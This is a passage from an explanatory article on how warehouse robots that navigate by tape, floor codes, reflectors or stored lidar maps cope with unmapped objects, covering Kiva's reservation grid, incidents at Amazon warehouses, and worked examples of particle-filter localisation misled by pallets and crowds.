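# How robots that navigate by fixed maps and markers respond to objects that are not on the map

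## How do these robots find their way?

Driverless vehicles carry goods through warehouses and factories. Some tow trailers, some lift pallets, and some slide under a set of shelves and carry it to a worker. The first driverless vehicles appeared in the 1950s. In 2025, Amazon received its one millionth robot (Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

Many of these vehicles steer by something people fixed in advance, such as a strip of tape, a grid of printed codes, reflectors on the walls, or a map in the vehicle's memory. Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz (2008), in *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses*, credit a controlled, known environment with making their warehouse robots practical. But a fixed reference describes the building as it was when someone laid the tape or saved the map, and objects can be left there afterwards. An unmapped object is anything the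 sensors can detect that the stored map or route plan does not contain, such as a pallet, a ladder or a person.

An automated guided vehicle (AGV) follows a set route or a path planned by a central computer. An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) locates itself on a stored map and can plan its own way round an obstacle. People in the trade use these terms more loosely. Two managers at the robot maker Vecna Robotics, writing in The Robot Report, describe suppliers who call a vehicle an AMR because it carries a laser scanner, and customers who call anything small an AMR and anything like a forklift an AGV. By their account, the American safety standard R15.08 distinguishes the two by behaviour, regardless of a vehicle's size or how it finds its position. An AGV stops at an obstacle until the obstacle is gone, while an AMR can drive round it. The standards institute ANSI lists a 2026 edition of Part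 1 of the standard, with no technical change from the 2020 text.

### Four fixed references

The oldest and strictest reference is a line on the floor or under it. Installers bury a wire along each route, lay magnetic tape, or apply a stripe that reacts to ultraviolet light. A sensor on the vehicle measures where the line is, and the controller corrects the heading to stay over it. At a junction of buried wires, the system activates whichever wire leads the right way, according to Trevor and Christensen's *Automated Guided Vehicle Survey*. The vehicle computes little else and doesn't need to estimate its position in the building, but it cannot leave the line without losing its orientation, according to TGW's *The Navigation for Warehouse Robots, AGVs, and AMR robots*, a vendor's overview. The method works as long as the line is intact and the floor above it is clear.

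Some robots navigate by a grid of floor codes, printed markers that each identify one cell and are usually two-dimensional barcodes. Between codes, the robot estimates its position by dead reckoning, adding up its wheel movements since the last known position. Small errors accumulate until the camera reads the next code and the robot corrects its position. *Optimization and Coordinated Autonomy in Mobile Fulfillment Systems* (Enright and Wurman, 2011) describes this combination in the robots of Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012. Since every cell has an address, software can search the grid for a path and change routes without anyone altering the floor. However, the codes must stay legible and in place, and the software's record of what stands in each cell must stay accurate. Restricting access to the floor helps keep that record accurate. Amazon confines its Hercules and Titan robots,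 which read floor codes, to areas that only authorised specialists may enter.

Some vehicles navigate by reflectors, which require no changes to the floor. Installers mount retroreflective strips around the building and enter their positions in a map. The strips send light straight back towards its source, so a rotating laser on the vehicle can measure the direction and distance of each one. From these measurements the vehicle computes its position and heading. It can travel wherever two or three reflectors are in view. Kollmorgen's *What is what in the driverless world* dates laser-guided vehicles to the early 1990s and credits the company's own NDC business with inventing them. The reflectors must stay visible and in their mapped positions. *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (Keith and La, 2024) notes that damage to reflectors can spoil localisation. Goods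 stacked in front of them can also spoil it, and Trevor and Christensen report that buyers of one manufacturer's AGVs typically prefer magnets in the floor where objects often block the reflectors.

The least restrictive of the four methods needs no markers. It uses an occupancy grid, a map divided into small cells, each marked free, occupied or unknown. *High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar* (Moravec and Elfes, 1984) describes an early one, built at Carnegie Mellon University for a robot with a ring of 24 sonar sensors. Sonar was cheap but imprecise, because an echo gave the distance to an object but not its position within a cone 30 degrees wide. The echo also implied that the cone was probably empty up to that distance. Moravec and Elfes combined many such readings, cell by cell, into a usable map.

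Today the sensor is usually a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance by timing reflected light. The university robotics course ENPM605 (2026) gives 5 cm as a typical size for a map cell. At that size, a map of 4,000 by 4,000 cells covers a site 200 metres square. Each laser beam lowers the probability that the cells it crosses are occupied and raises it for the cell where the beam ends. In the course's example, the probability for a cell at the edge of a thin obstacle rises from 65% to 80% after a second hit, falls to 70% when a beam misses the obstacle and crosses the cell, and rises to 85% on the next hit.

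To make the map, someone drives the robot round the site while software estimates the map and the robot's position together, a technique called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). They then save the map as an image in which each cell is white for free, black for occupied or grey for unknown. The image doesn't record how certain the software was that a black cell was occupied, so a pallet that happened to be in the aisle that day is marked the same way as a wall.

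In daily work the robot loads this file and searches for the position and heading at which its latest laser scan best fits the map. Nav2, a standard open-source navigation package, has a localisation module called *AMCL* that does this "in a given known map". The method depends on most of the mapped surfaces still being there. BlueBotics' *AGV Navigation Methods 2*, a vendor's guide, presents it as an advantage that the map never changes unless something major does, such as the position of a wall. But a warehouse changes more often than its map does. In *Vision-Language Model Reasoning for Contextual Semantic Mapping in Intralogistics*, Rüdt, Pang and colleagues (2026) find that current systems often struggle with shelves, pallets and vehicles that change over time, and may need frequent remapping.

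Many sites mix methods. A vehicle may use a stored map to cross the hall, then switch to tape or floor codes for the last stretch to a conveyor, where errors of a few millimetres matter.

### Three jobs and a cardboard box

Whatever reference it uses, a robot needs localisation, path planning and safety. Localisation estimates the robot's position and heading, and path planning chooses a route from there to the goal. A safety system can stop the robot regardless of what the other two produce.

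Suppose somebody leaves a knee-high cardboard box in an aisle, and an AMR with a stored map comes along.

The box has little effect on localisation. The beams that hit it measure a shorter distance than the map predicts, because the map shows free floor there. But the box blocks only a few beams. The rest still reach the racks and walls, so the best-fitting position hardly changes. A long row of boxes would block many more beams and could shift the position noticeably.

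The stored map doesn't show the box, so the planner uses a costmap, a grid that combines the stored map with live sensor data and marks where the robot can drive. Once the lidar detects the box, its cells are marked as blocked, and the planner computes a path around them. A controller turns that path into speed commands. If the racks leave too little room on either side of the box, the robot has to wait or find another aisle.

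Meanwhile, the safety system monitors the protective field, the area around the vehicle where any detected object triggers an automatic halt, or safety stop. Its main sensor is usually a laser scanner mounted near the ground. Trevor and Christensen also list bumpers that stop the vehicle on contact and emergency stop buttons. According to Keith and La, a typical safety scanner covers 270 degrees and responds in 67 milliseconds. At 1.5 metres per second, the speed of several robots in their review, the vehicle travels about 10 cm in that time, before it starts to brake.

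The safety system needs neither the map nor the robot's position, so it still works when the navigation software goes wrong. It responds to the box exactly as it would to a pair of legs. If the planner steers round the box early enough, nothing enters the protective field and the robot doesn't stop. If the box is just round a corner, the safety system stops the robot before the planner can steer round it. The International Federation of Robotics' *New U.S. Standard Sets the Bar for Industrial Mobile Robot Safety* describes both responses in a Swiss factory, where a robot reroutes round an unexpected stack of pallets but stops when an employee walks up to it.

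The safety system decides when to stop the robot independently of the navigation system, but the two sometimes share sensors. Keith and La list one robot with two safety scanners, 3D cameras and proximity sensors, and another that navigates using data from its safety scanners. If the scanners on a robot like the second miss a surface, it may be missing from both the costmap and the protective field.

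If the same box is in front of an AGV that follows tape, the guidance sensor does not register it, because the sensor measures only the tape. The vehicle has no alternative path to plan, so only the safety stop keeps it from hitting the box. B56.5, the older American standard for AGVs, lets the vehicle restart by itself once the obstacle has gone. That rule suits pedestrians, who walk on, but a box keeps the vehicle stopped until somebody picks it up.

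### Inputs the designers did not plan for

Engineers write some parts of a robot's software by hand, including most of the code that fits a laser scan to a map. They train other parts on data, commonly including the software that classifies obstacles in camera images. Both kinds of software can receive input they were not designed or trained to handle. The usual term for this, out-of-distribution input, comes from machine learning.

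*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) concedes that "out-of-distribution" has no agreed precise definition, and offers two ways of looking at it. In the first, the training examples come from one probability distribution, P_train, and the data during deployment come from another, P_test. Any difference between the two is a distributional shift. In covariate shift, the inputs x change while the right answer for a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. The paper's example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

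The second view starts from the model and involves finding the region of inputs where its individual predictions can be trusted. A model can fail outside that region even when the data distribution has not shifted, because training sets are finite and an object that appears once in ten thousand images may have almost no effect on what the model learns.

Neither view fits the hand-written parts as it stands, because those parts have no training data and so no P_train for the cardboard box to depart from. One example is the scoring rule in a common localisation method. For each candidate position, the software calculates how far each laser beam would travel through the stored map before reaching an occupied cell, then compares those distances with the real ones. The rule assumes that beams end at mapped surfaces, so the sensor model is wrong about the beams that hit the box.

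For a robot that combines hand-built and trained models, out-of-distribution input is sensor data unlike the conditions for which those models were built or trained. When a hand-built model fails, an engineer can find the assumption responsible in its scoring rule and add an allowance for unexpected sensor returns. A trained detector has no such rule to edit, so it needs new data, adaptation or an outside check. The two kinds of failure may be hard to tell apart in operation, because both give the robot a position or label in the normal format, often with normal confidence. Sinha and colleagues note that image classifiers are often confidently wrong on out-of-distribution data.

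Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when conditions differ modestly from those assumed in the design. Sinha and colleagues report that even the best learned models of their time were extremely sensitive to subtle shifts. The term is only meaningful when applied to a specific kind of performance, such as throughput or safety. An AGV that halts in front of an empty carton has brittle throughput, because a small, light obstacle stops its work completely. Its safety is not brittle, since nobody got hurt and the vehicle did what its designers intended. A robot that keeps driving on a wrong position estimate may maintain its throughput but become unsafe.

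Semantic understanding means knowing what an object is and what that implies, as well as where its surface lies. Occupancy grids lack it by design. Carnegie Mellon University's *Occupancy Grids in 1984* says the original idea "mapped locations rather than objects". An occupied cell looks the same whether it holds an empty carton, a gas cylinder or a crouching mechanic, although a sensible driver would treat them very differently. Some robots in current fleets do recognize objects, including some that steer by floor codes. Amazon says the forward 3D camera on one of these, Hercules, identifies people, shelving units, other robots and anything else in the way.

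An unmapped object can cause trouble in four ways:

- It can block the route, as the box does.
- It can corrupt localisation, if enough of the laser beams land on it instead of on mapped surfaces.
- It can go undetected. MHI's *AGV & AMR Navigation Systems*, an industry group's overview, names glass and reflective surfaces as difficulties for lidar, and a flat scanning beam near the floor passes under a load that juts out at chest height.
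- It can be in plain view of the sensors and still be misjudged, for instance when the software treats a hanging plastic sheet as a wall, or a person about to step forward as a post.

Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. For example, even the best path planner will still send a robot into a pane of glass that its sensors missed.

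## What happens when something lies on a marked grid or taped route?

A fallen object on a grid of floor codes usually blocks one cell, and software can steer the robots around that cell once the blockage is recorded. If the robots follow tape instead, the same object blocks the whole route. Kiva Systems designed the grid with the fullest public description, and Amazon took it over when it bought the company.

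### The Kiva system

In a Kiva warehouse, goods sit on pods, which are portable shelving units about three feet square. A low, flat robot drives under a pod, lifts it slightly and carries it to a station at the edge of the floor, where a worker picks out the items for an order. The robot then returns the pod to storage. Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz describe a warehouse in Pennsylvania with more than 150 of these robots, and by 2011 Enright and Wurman had reported a site with 1,000.

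Every cell of the floor has an adhesive marker, according to Control Design's *Independent Handling* (2009), an interview with the Kiva engineer Pete Mansfield. The markers are 40 inches (about a metre) apart, according to Robohub's *Meet the drone that already delivers your packages, Kiva robot teardown* (2016), which describes the investor Ben Einstein's teardown of an older robot.

The robot decides very little. Wurman and colleagues describe a central program, the Job Manager, that chooses which robot will carry which pod to which station. Each robot also has a software agent, which plans a path with A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network of points. Mansfield says these agents are in the central control system. Xconomy's *Kiva’s Robots Hit Their Stride…er, Slide* (2008) describes the robots as having "very little intelligence and no initiative".

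With hundreds of robots on one floor, a short path isn't enough, because two robots may need the same cell at the same moment. The system handles this with reservations. D’Andrea, Wurman and colleagues (2008), in *System and Method for Coordinating Movement of Mobile Drive Units*, a patent application, set out the procedure:

1. The robot requests a path to its destination, and the planning software sends one.
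2. The robot requests a reservation for the first segment of the path, which may be one cell or several.
3. The software grants the request if no other robot holds that segment, and the robot starts to move.
4. Before it reaches the end of the segment, for instance when it has covered 75% of it, the robot requests the next one. If the answer comes in time, it doesn't have to stop.
5. The robot releases cells as it leaves them, or all together at the end of the segment.

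The software can also reserve a slightly larger area than the robot requested, in case the robot's position estimate is inaccurate.

Reservations prevent collisions only between robots that make them. To detect anything else, such as a cardboard box, the robot depends on its own sensors. Einstein found infrared sensors and a bumper on the outer shell. The bumper contains a flexible tube attached to a pressure sensor, and the robot stops all movement as soon as the pressure changes.

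The patent application also covers robots that follow one another closely in the same direction. Each robot can broadcast a signal that identifies it, so the robot behind can distinguish it from an obstacle. If the object ahead is a robot moving the same way, the robot behind adjusts its speed and continues. It stops for any other object.

### A box in cell B4

Suppose part of the floor has two rows, A and B, and six columns, and robots can drive along either row. A box has fallen off a pod into cell B4, but the software still lists the cell as free. Two loaded robots are heading for the picking station at B6, and a third is about to enter at B1.

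| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | free | free | free | free | free | free |
| B | second robot | first robot | free | box | free | station |

The first robot's path runs straight along row B. It requests B3 and B4 as one segment, and the software grants the request because no other robot holds either cell. In the simplest version that D'Andrea and colleagues describe, the software checks nothing else. The robot drives into B3, its infrared sensors detect the box, and it stops there. It has released B2 but still holds B3 and B4.

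The second robot now requests B2 and B3. The software refuses because the first robot holds B3. The second robot may wait and try again, request a different path, or request a shorter segment. If it requests only B2, the software grants the request, and the robot moves into B2 and stops. The third robot then enters B1 and stops too.

The second and third robots have not detected the box. They have stopped because of a reservation, as they would in ordinary traffic. The software therefore cannot determine the cause from the queue alone, and only the first robot has sensor data that could explain it.

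In the patent application, the first robot has several options. It can stay where it is and check its sensor at intervals until the obstacle has gone, which works for an obstacle that will move by itself but not for a box. It can alert the management software or a human operator, who can have the box removed. Or it can request a new path.

Planning a new path helps only if the software has marked B4, where the box is, as blocked. The direct route from B3 to the station takes three moves (B4, B5, B6), and the shortest route around the box takes five (A3, A4, A5, B5, B6). As long as B4 is listed as free, A* will return the three-move route again, and the box will still block the robot.

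Once the software marks B4 as blocked, the five-move path becomes the shortest. The first robot loses two moves. The second, starting from B2, needs six moves instead of four, so it also loses two. D'Andrea and colleagues allow the software to send new paths to robots that are already travelling, so it doesn't have to wait for requests from robots further back. Robots that get their paths after B4 is marked never join the queue.

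The detour affects other robots too, though, because everything bound for the station now goes through A4. If row A was already busy, two streams of robots have to take turns at that cell. If the box had landed across the line between A4 and B4, it would have blocked both rows and cut the station off from this side. Loaded robots also have fewer ways around an obstacle, because a robot carrying a pod needs a clear lane, while an empty one is low enough to drive underneath stored pods.

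When somebody removes the box, the software has to list B4 as free again. Otherwise the robots will keep detouring around an empty cell.

A patent application describes what a system may do, so it doesn't show which of these options Kiva installed. Two parts of the example have better evidence. Mansfield told Control Design that the robots sense objects that have fallen in their path. Wurman and colleagues report that blocking cells worked in a customer's warehouse, where an electrician had to drive a cherry picker, a vehicle with a raised platform, onto the floor to reach the rafters. Kiva's staff used their software to block off a large area, the robots drove round it, and the workers at the stations went on filling orders. In that case people knew about the obstacle before any robot met it, whereas the system would first have to detect a fallen box.

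### Popcorn butter

Some spills don't stop a robot. In 2018 Tye Brady, chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, told a conference audience about a container of popcorn butter that fell off a pod and got squashed. Robots drove through the butter, slipped and got what he called "an encoder error", according to MIT Technology Review's *The secret to stopping the robot apocalypse?*. The software may simply have kept planning paths through the cell because it was still listed as free, although the reporter wrote that the "curious" robots wanted to look at the mess. A thin layer of butter is also hard to detect with sensors designed to find objects ahead.

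Slipping is a traction fault, since the wheels turn but the robot doesn't move as far as it should. It is also a localisation fault, because between floor codes the robot works out its position from its wheels. An encoder on each motor measures how far the wheel has turned, and the robot converts this into distance as if the wheel never slipped.

The robot estimates that it has moved forward by (L + R)/2 and turned by (R − L)/b radians, where L and R are the distances for the left and right wheels and b is the gap between the wheels. Suppose the wheels are 50 cm apart and both turn far enough to cover 20 cm, but the left wheel slips and covers only 15 cm. The encoders measure 20 cm on both sides, so the robot calculates that it went 20 cm straight ahead. It actually went about 17.5 cm and turned left by 5/50 = 0.1 radians, almost 6 degrees.

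The small error in distance matters less than the error in heading. If the robot drives another metre with perfect grip, it ends up about 10 cm to the left of its intended line. By then it should be over the next floor code, which would let it correct its estimate. But if the robot has drifted too far for its camera to see the code, or if there is butter on the code, it gets no correction and the error keeps growing. It may then enter a cell it hasn't reserved, where the software could be sending another robot.

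Other sensors can catch some slips. Mansfield mentions a rate gyro, which measures the robot's turning rate independently of the wheels. In the example, the gyro would register a 6-degree turn while the encoders registered none, and the software could treat the disagreement as a fault. But if both wheels slipped equally, the gyro would register nothing unusual, and the error would remain until the robot reached the next readable code.

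Brady doesn't explain what triggered the encoder error. It may have been a disagreement of this kind, or a motor controller may have detected a wheel spinning faster than commanded. Either way, the robots seem to have detected a problem with their own motion, and nothing in the story suggests that they detected the butter. A fault on one robot keeps the next one out of the spill only if the software connects the fault to the cell.

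### Bear repellent

A can of bear repellent released its contents at Amazon's warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, on 5 December 2018. Twenty-four workers went to hospital, one in critical condition, and 30 more received treatment at the site, according to Youn (2018), in *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray*.

Fortune (2018) carried an early account in which the can fell off a shelf and discharged. John Nalbone, a township official, then told Youn that an investigation had found that "an automated machine" punctured it. Many headlines called the machine a robot, but Nalbone didn't say what kind of machine it was, and Amazon's warehouses also contain other automated equipment, such as robotic arms that stack containers. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, had opened an investigation that could take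 up to six months. The following June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) still wrote only of an "automated machine". The Robbinsville case is therefore weak evidence about mobile robots, and no evidence that one failed to detect an object on the floor.

In 2015 a robot ran over a can of bear repellent at an Amazon warehouse in Haslet, Texas, according to public records that the journalist Jessica Bruder found and Wired's *Amazon Has a History of Bear Repellent Accidents* (2018) reported. Amazon confirmed to Wired that there had been an accident, but its spokesperson said she didn't have exact information on the root cause.

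Neither the planning software nor an occupancy grid distinguishes a can of repellent from an empty carton. This does no harm as long as the robot stops for both. The risk comes from objects too small or too low for its sensors to detect.

### How people get onto the floor

Someone eventually has to remove the box, butter or can. Mansfield described the Kiva floor as "inside the machine" and off-limits to people while the system was running. Workers handled the pods only at the edge, where they put goods in or took them out.

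As the cherry picker case shows, staff can manually mark an area as blocked in the software and send people in after the robots have been routed elsewhere. The robots don't have to detect anyone, provided that the people stay inside the marked area. This method suits planned work, such as an electrical repair, better than retrieving a single fallen item, because staff have to decide in advance how much floor to close and for how long.

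Amazon later gave some of its technicians a vest that does this as they walk. Amazon describes how it is used by Gregory Moss, one of 25 to 30 people on his shift in a California warehouse who wear it. When an item falls out of a pod, Moss activates an access path on the vest and walks out to retrieve it. Robots slow down or change route to avoid the area where he is working, and stop if they get too close.

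The vest sends a signal to the control software, which can then adjust the robots' paths in advance to account for the wearer. The vest doesn't locate the fallen item. A person who walks onto the floor outside a blocked-off area without a vest is an unmapped object, which the robots can detect only with their own sensors.

*System and Method for Transporting Personnel Within an Active Workspace*, a patent application, proposes a more elaborate solution. A person would cross the floor in an enclosed vehicle coordinated with the working robots, so the vehicle would in effect be another robot in the traffic plan. The system would also keep unauthorised objects out of certain protected areas.

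### The case for a closed floor

Keeping people and forklifts off the floor removes most of the objects the robots would otherwise have to handle. The remaining objects are mostly other robots and pods, which the control software already tracks, so each robot can be simple.

The argument is stronger for a large fleet. Enright and Wurman give the example of 1,000 robots that each make a round trip in five minutes, or 12,000 trips an hour. If robots met an unexpected object on one trip in 100, there would be 120 encounters an hour, or one every 30 seconds. At one trip in 10,000, there would be about one an hour. A company can send out a technician once an hour but not every 30 seconds, so keeping the floor clean may be more useful than making the robots smarter.

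ASME's *The Proving Grounds* reports that a robot-only area can also hold up to 25% more stock, because the shelves can stand closer together, and that it needs no heating or lighting. Wurman and colleagues point out that when one robot fails, the rest of the floor keeps running, whereas a failed conveyor can stop everything. The rest of the floor also keeps running when a box lies in one cell, if the robots have another lane to use.

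Much of the criticism in ASME's article comes from Bruce Welty, whose company ran its warehouse on Kiva robots until Amazon kept the technology for itself. He then co-founded a competitor, Locus Robotics, which gave him a commercial reason to find fault. He also had four years' experience with the system. He said that the floor stickers needed upkeep, and that dust and grime clogged the robots' exposed drives and stopped them. Workers had to go into the robot area to pick up fallen items. The infrared sensors did not always prevent serious accidents. The article gives no details of these accidents, so it is hard to judge how far the sensors were to blame.

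A fence keeps people off the floor, but it doesn't prevent the fallen items Welty complained about, because the goods are already inside, in open bins that robots lift, turn and carry all day. The butter fell off a pod, and so did the item in Moss's example. Fencing the floor therefore makes unmapped objects rarer but doesn't eliminate them. It also leaves the robots poorly equipped for the ones that remain, because a designer who expects an empty floor has less reason to pay for better sensors.

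The closed floor is expensive too. Welty spent more than $10 million and had to arrange his whole warehouse around the system. Jerome Dubois, a former Kiva executive, co-founded another competitor, 6 River Systems, whose robots work among people. He said Kiva cost $500,000 for each packing station, compared with $60,000 for his robots, but conceded that his were less efficient.

### Tape, and Amazon's later robots

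A taped route has no second lane, so the box from cell B4 would hold up the first cart and every cart behind it until somebody removed the box. Using software to mark the spot as blocked wouldn't help. A bypass made of extra tape would help only carts that hadn't yet passed the junction where it begins.

*What’s Going on With Amazon’s “High-Tech” Warehouse Robots?*, by Ackerman, describes Kermit, an Amazon cart that also uses this method to carry empty containers back to the start of the line. It follows magnetic tape and speeds up, slows down or changes course according to tags along the way. In about 2021, Amazon was testing it at several American sites and planned to introduce it at a dozen or more others that year. Ackerman objected that busy warehouses have blocked paths all the time and that a cart like this can't even move over a couple of feet to get past an obstacle. That describes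 the limitation fairly, but how much it matters depends on the job. A late delivery of empty containers is probably less disruptive than a late delivery of goods.

Floor codes have lasted much better. Amazon Robotics' *Kicking Ro-butt* (2020), a set of safety slides that Amazon appears to have updated later, describes robots that navigate by bar-code stickers on the floor and says more than 800,000 have been built and deployed. Amazon's Hercules and Titan robots still use floor codes. The camera on Hercules can identify objects, whereas the older infrared sensors could detect only that something was there.

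Bert, another robot Amazon was testing in about 2021, was a bigger change. Amazon intended it to work outside the restricted areas, where an employee could summon it to carry something across the building, so it would routinely have to cope with people, carts and other obstacles. Ackerman was unimpressed by the slow speed and human chaperones in Amazon's video, and experts at three other robot companies told him that Bert looked at least two years behind the commercial state of the art. He wrote that most of those competitors had already abandoned tape for robots that navigate by a stored map.

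## How do unmapped objects mislead a robot that uses a stored map?

A robot with a stored map can drive around a box that would stop a cart that follows tape on the floor. But it finds its position by comparing its lidar readings with the map, and a long row of unmapped pallets or a crowd can make a wrong position fit the readings better than the right one. The robot then plans its path from the wrong position.

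### Guess, move, weight and resample

Nav2's AMCL module takes its name from adaptive Monte Carlo localisation. Dellaert, Fox, Burgard and Thrun introduced the basic method in 1999. The software keeps a few hundred or a few thousand guesses, called particles, instead of a single position. Each particle is a complete pose, with an x coordinate, a y coordinate and a heading. The method has four steps:

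1. Guess. The software scatters particles around the starting position an operator has entered, or over the whole map if nobody knows where the robot is.
2. Move. As the robot drives, the software shifts every particle by the distance and turn measured at the wheels. It adds a small random error to each one, because wheels slip, so the particles gradually spread out.
3. Weight. When a laser scan arrives, the software calculates how probable that scan would be from each particle's pose. The result is the particle's weight.
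4. Resample. The software draws a new set of particles from the old set, choosing heavier ones more often. Good guesses multiply and poor ones disappear.

It then repeats the last three steps as the robot drives. The adaptive version uses more particles when they are spread out and fewer when they are close together.

*Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1999) illustrates the principle with a robot in a corridor with several identical doors. When the robot detects a door, every position beside a door becomes more likely. After it moves a metre and detects another door, only one position on the map fits both readings. If someone has closed or hidden one of the doors, the same reasoning can give the wrong position.

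### The beam model

To weight a particle, the software needs each beam's expected range, z*, which is the distance on the map from the particle's pose to the first occupied cell. The beam model then gives the probability density of the range z that the lidar actually measured:

p(z) = a · N(z; z*, σ) + b · S(z) + c · M(z) + d / R

The four weights a, b, c and d add up to 1, and each term covers a different kind of reading:

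- N is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the expected range. Its width σ allows for errors in the sensor and the map.
- S covers readings that are unexpectedly short because something stands in front of the mapped surface.
- M covers readings at the sensor's maximum range, which usually mean that no echo came back.
- The last term is a uniform floor. It spreads a small probability evenly over the whole range R, for readings that nothing else explains.

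Fox and colleagues used a similar model without a separate floor, and fitted it to eleven million pairs of expected and measured distances. To model short readings, they assumed that an unmapped object was equally likely to be anywhere. The probability of a beam hitting one then falls with distance, because a nearer object may already have stopped the beam.

Without the other terms, one bad reading could eliminate a good particle. If σ is 10 cm and a reading is a metre off, the Gaussian falls to about 2 × 10⁻²² of its peak. The other terms set a floor that limits the penalty from each reading, but the penalties still add up over many beams.

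### A row of pallets that looks like a wall

Suppose a robot faces a wall 5 metres away, and somebody has stacked pallets against part of it. The front of the stack is 1 metre closer than the wall. Of the robot's 60 beams, 35 hit the pallets and measure 4 metres, while 25 pass beside them and measure 5 metres. (The example treats the beams as parallel.)

This example omits the short-reading and maximum-range terms to keep the arithmetic simple. The Gaussian has a σ of 0.1 metres and a weight of 0.95, and the floor has a weight of 0.05 spread over 20 metres, or 0.0025 per metre. A reading that fits perfectly scores about 3.79, nearly all of it from the Gaussian, while a reading that is a metre off scores 0.0025 from the floor alone. The ratio is about 1,500, which has a natural logarithm of 7.3, so each misfitting beam lowers a particle's log-likelihood by 7.3 nats compared with a perfect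 fit. A nat is a unit of evidence on a logarithmic scale, and each one changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| Particle's pose | 35 beams on the pallets | 25 beams on the wall | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m from the wall (right) | misfit, 256 nats | fit | 256 nats |
| 4 m from the wall (wrong) | fit | misfit, 183 nats | 183 nats |

The wrong pose scores about 73 nats higher than the true one, which means odds of more than 10³¹ to one in its favour. After resampling, practically every particle would be in a tight cluster a metre from the robot's true position, and the software would report that wrong position as precise.

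This can only happen if some particles are already near the wrong pose. A robot that has been tracking its position well may have no particles a metre away, and then the 25 good beams keep the estimate in place. The risk is greater at start-up, or after the wheels have slipped and the particles have spread out.

A crowd of visitors misled one of the CoBots, robots that escorted visitors and carried objects at Carnegie Mellon University, about its position. *Localization and Navigation of the CoBots Over Long-term Deployments* (Biswas and Veloso, 2013) describes the robot crossing a bridge with glass walls during an open house. Its sensors couldn't detect the glass, and wheel slip had left it unsure how far along the bridge it was. A large group of visitors stood at the far end. The software classified the group as a flat vertical surface, and some of the particles (the software's candidate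 positions for the robot) lay near a place where the map did have a wall. The position estimate converged there. The robot then tried to turn into a corridor too early, detected a real wall in front of it, and stopped.

A stack of pallets only 20 cm deep causes a different problem, because its readings still fall within the Gaussian and the best-fitting pose is a compromise between fitting the pallets and fitting the wall. With 35 beams on the pallets and 25 on the wall, the estimate moves about 12 cm towards the wall, even if no particle is far from the true pose. That error matters at a conveyor, though it may not in the middle of an aisle.

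### Sixty beams are not sixty witnesses

The software reaches 73 nats by multiplying the probabilities of all 60 beams, which is correct only if the beams are independent once the pose is known. They aren't independent, because if one beam hits a row of pallets, its neighbours probably do too. The 35 misfits are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to 35. The same mistake occurs over time. Localisation software normally assumes a static world, in which only the robot's position systematically affects the readings, so it counts ten scans of the same pallets as ten separate pieces of evidence.

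Engineers can reduce the software's overconfidence in several ways. One is subsampling, which uses only some of the beams. With ten beams, of which six hit the pallets and four hit the wall, the wrong pose scores about 15 nats higher than the right one, instead of 73. Zimmerman, Wiesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Onboard Localization in Changing Environments Exploiting Text Spotting*, keep all the beams but take the geometric mean of their probabilities. In the pallet example, this divides the 73 nats by 60, which leaves a difference of only 1.2 nats, or odds of about three to one for the wrong pose. With both methods, the wrong pose still scores higher, and the difference grows with every scan.

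The short-reading term can change which pose scores best, because it makes the penalty for a short reading smaller than the penalty for a long one. Pallets in front of a wall can explain a reading that is too short, but no added object can explain a beam that seems to have gone through the wall. Suppose the short-reading term takes a weight of 0.10 from the Gaussian and spreads it evenly over the 5 metres in front of the wall. The penalty is then about 5.0 nats for a short reading and 7.2 for a long one. The total penalty is 176 nats for the right pose and 180 for the wrong one, so the right pose scores slightly better. If the pallets blocked one more beam, the wrong pose would score better again.

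In this example the term raises the tipping point from 30 hidden beams to 35. It helps less if the other 25 beams hit a wall behind the robot, because those readings are also too short for the wrong pose, and the term discounts them too. Fox and colleagues similarly found that, in practice, a model of this kind works when blockage is occasional but not when more than half of the readings are corrupted.

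### Filtering out a crowd

Fox and colleagues needed something stronger for two museum tour robots, because visitors often surrounded the robots. Instead of using particles, their software divided the map into cells, usually 10 to 40 cm wide, and kept a probability for every combination of cell and heading. But it scored each reading against the map in much the same way as particle-based software does, so a crowd caused the same problem.

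Two filters can discard suspicious readings before the software uses them. The entropy filter keeps a reading only if it makes the position estimate more certain. The distance filter discards a reading if it is more than 99% likely to be shorter than the map predicts.

The filters were compared by replaying data that the robot Rhino had recorded in a museum in Bonn. One recording covered 2 hours with the museum closed, and the other covered 4.8 hours at its busiest, when visitors corrupted more than half the readings for long periods. The position counted as lost when the estimate was more than 45 cm off for at least 20 seconds. A separate test used data altered to simulate someone picking the robot up, turning it round and putting it down up to a metre away.

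| | No filter | Entropy filter | Distance filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time lost, museum closed | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Time lost, museum crowded | 26.8% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Average recovery after a forced error, museum crowded | 269 s | 1,310 s | 235 s |

Both filters worked well while the estimate was roughly right. The entropy filter recovered badly because it discards readings that contradict the current estimate, which are the ones a lost robot needs. The test's reference path came from the localisation software itself, averaged over repeated runs and checked by eye, so an error common to all the runs could have gone unnoticed.

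During its museum tours, Rhino used the entropy filter and covered more than 18 km in six days, with only one collision that the team blamed on software. It hit an obstacle its sensors couldn't detect because its position estimate was off by slightly more than the 30 cm safety margin. The team then developed the distance filter, which the second robot, Minerva, used over 44 km in a museum in Washington.

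### Objects that stay put

Visitors keep moving, so the bad readings they cause keep changing and rarely support one wrong position for long. A row of pallets stands still while the robot passes, so it supports the same wrong position in every scan. Pallets are called semi-static because they may be elsewhere the next time the robot passes. In *Localizing in semi-static & cluttered environments with map updates*, a master's thesis written with the AGV maker AGVE, Jubro Kool and Lillskog (2019) point out that discarding readings from moving objects works for people and cars but not for pallets in a warehouse. AGVE already had a method that needed no reflectors, but that method required a clear view of walls and corners.

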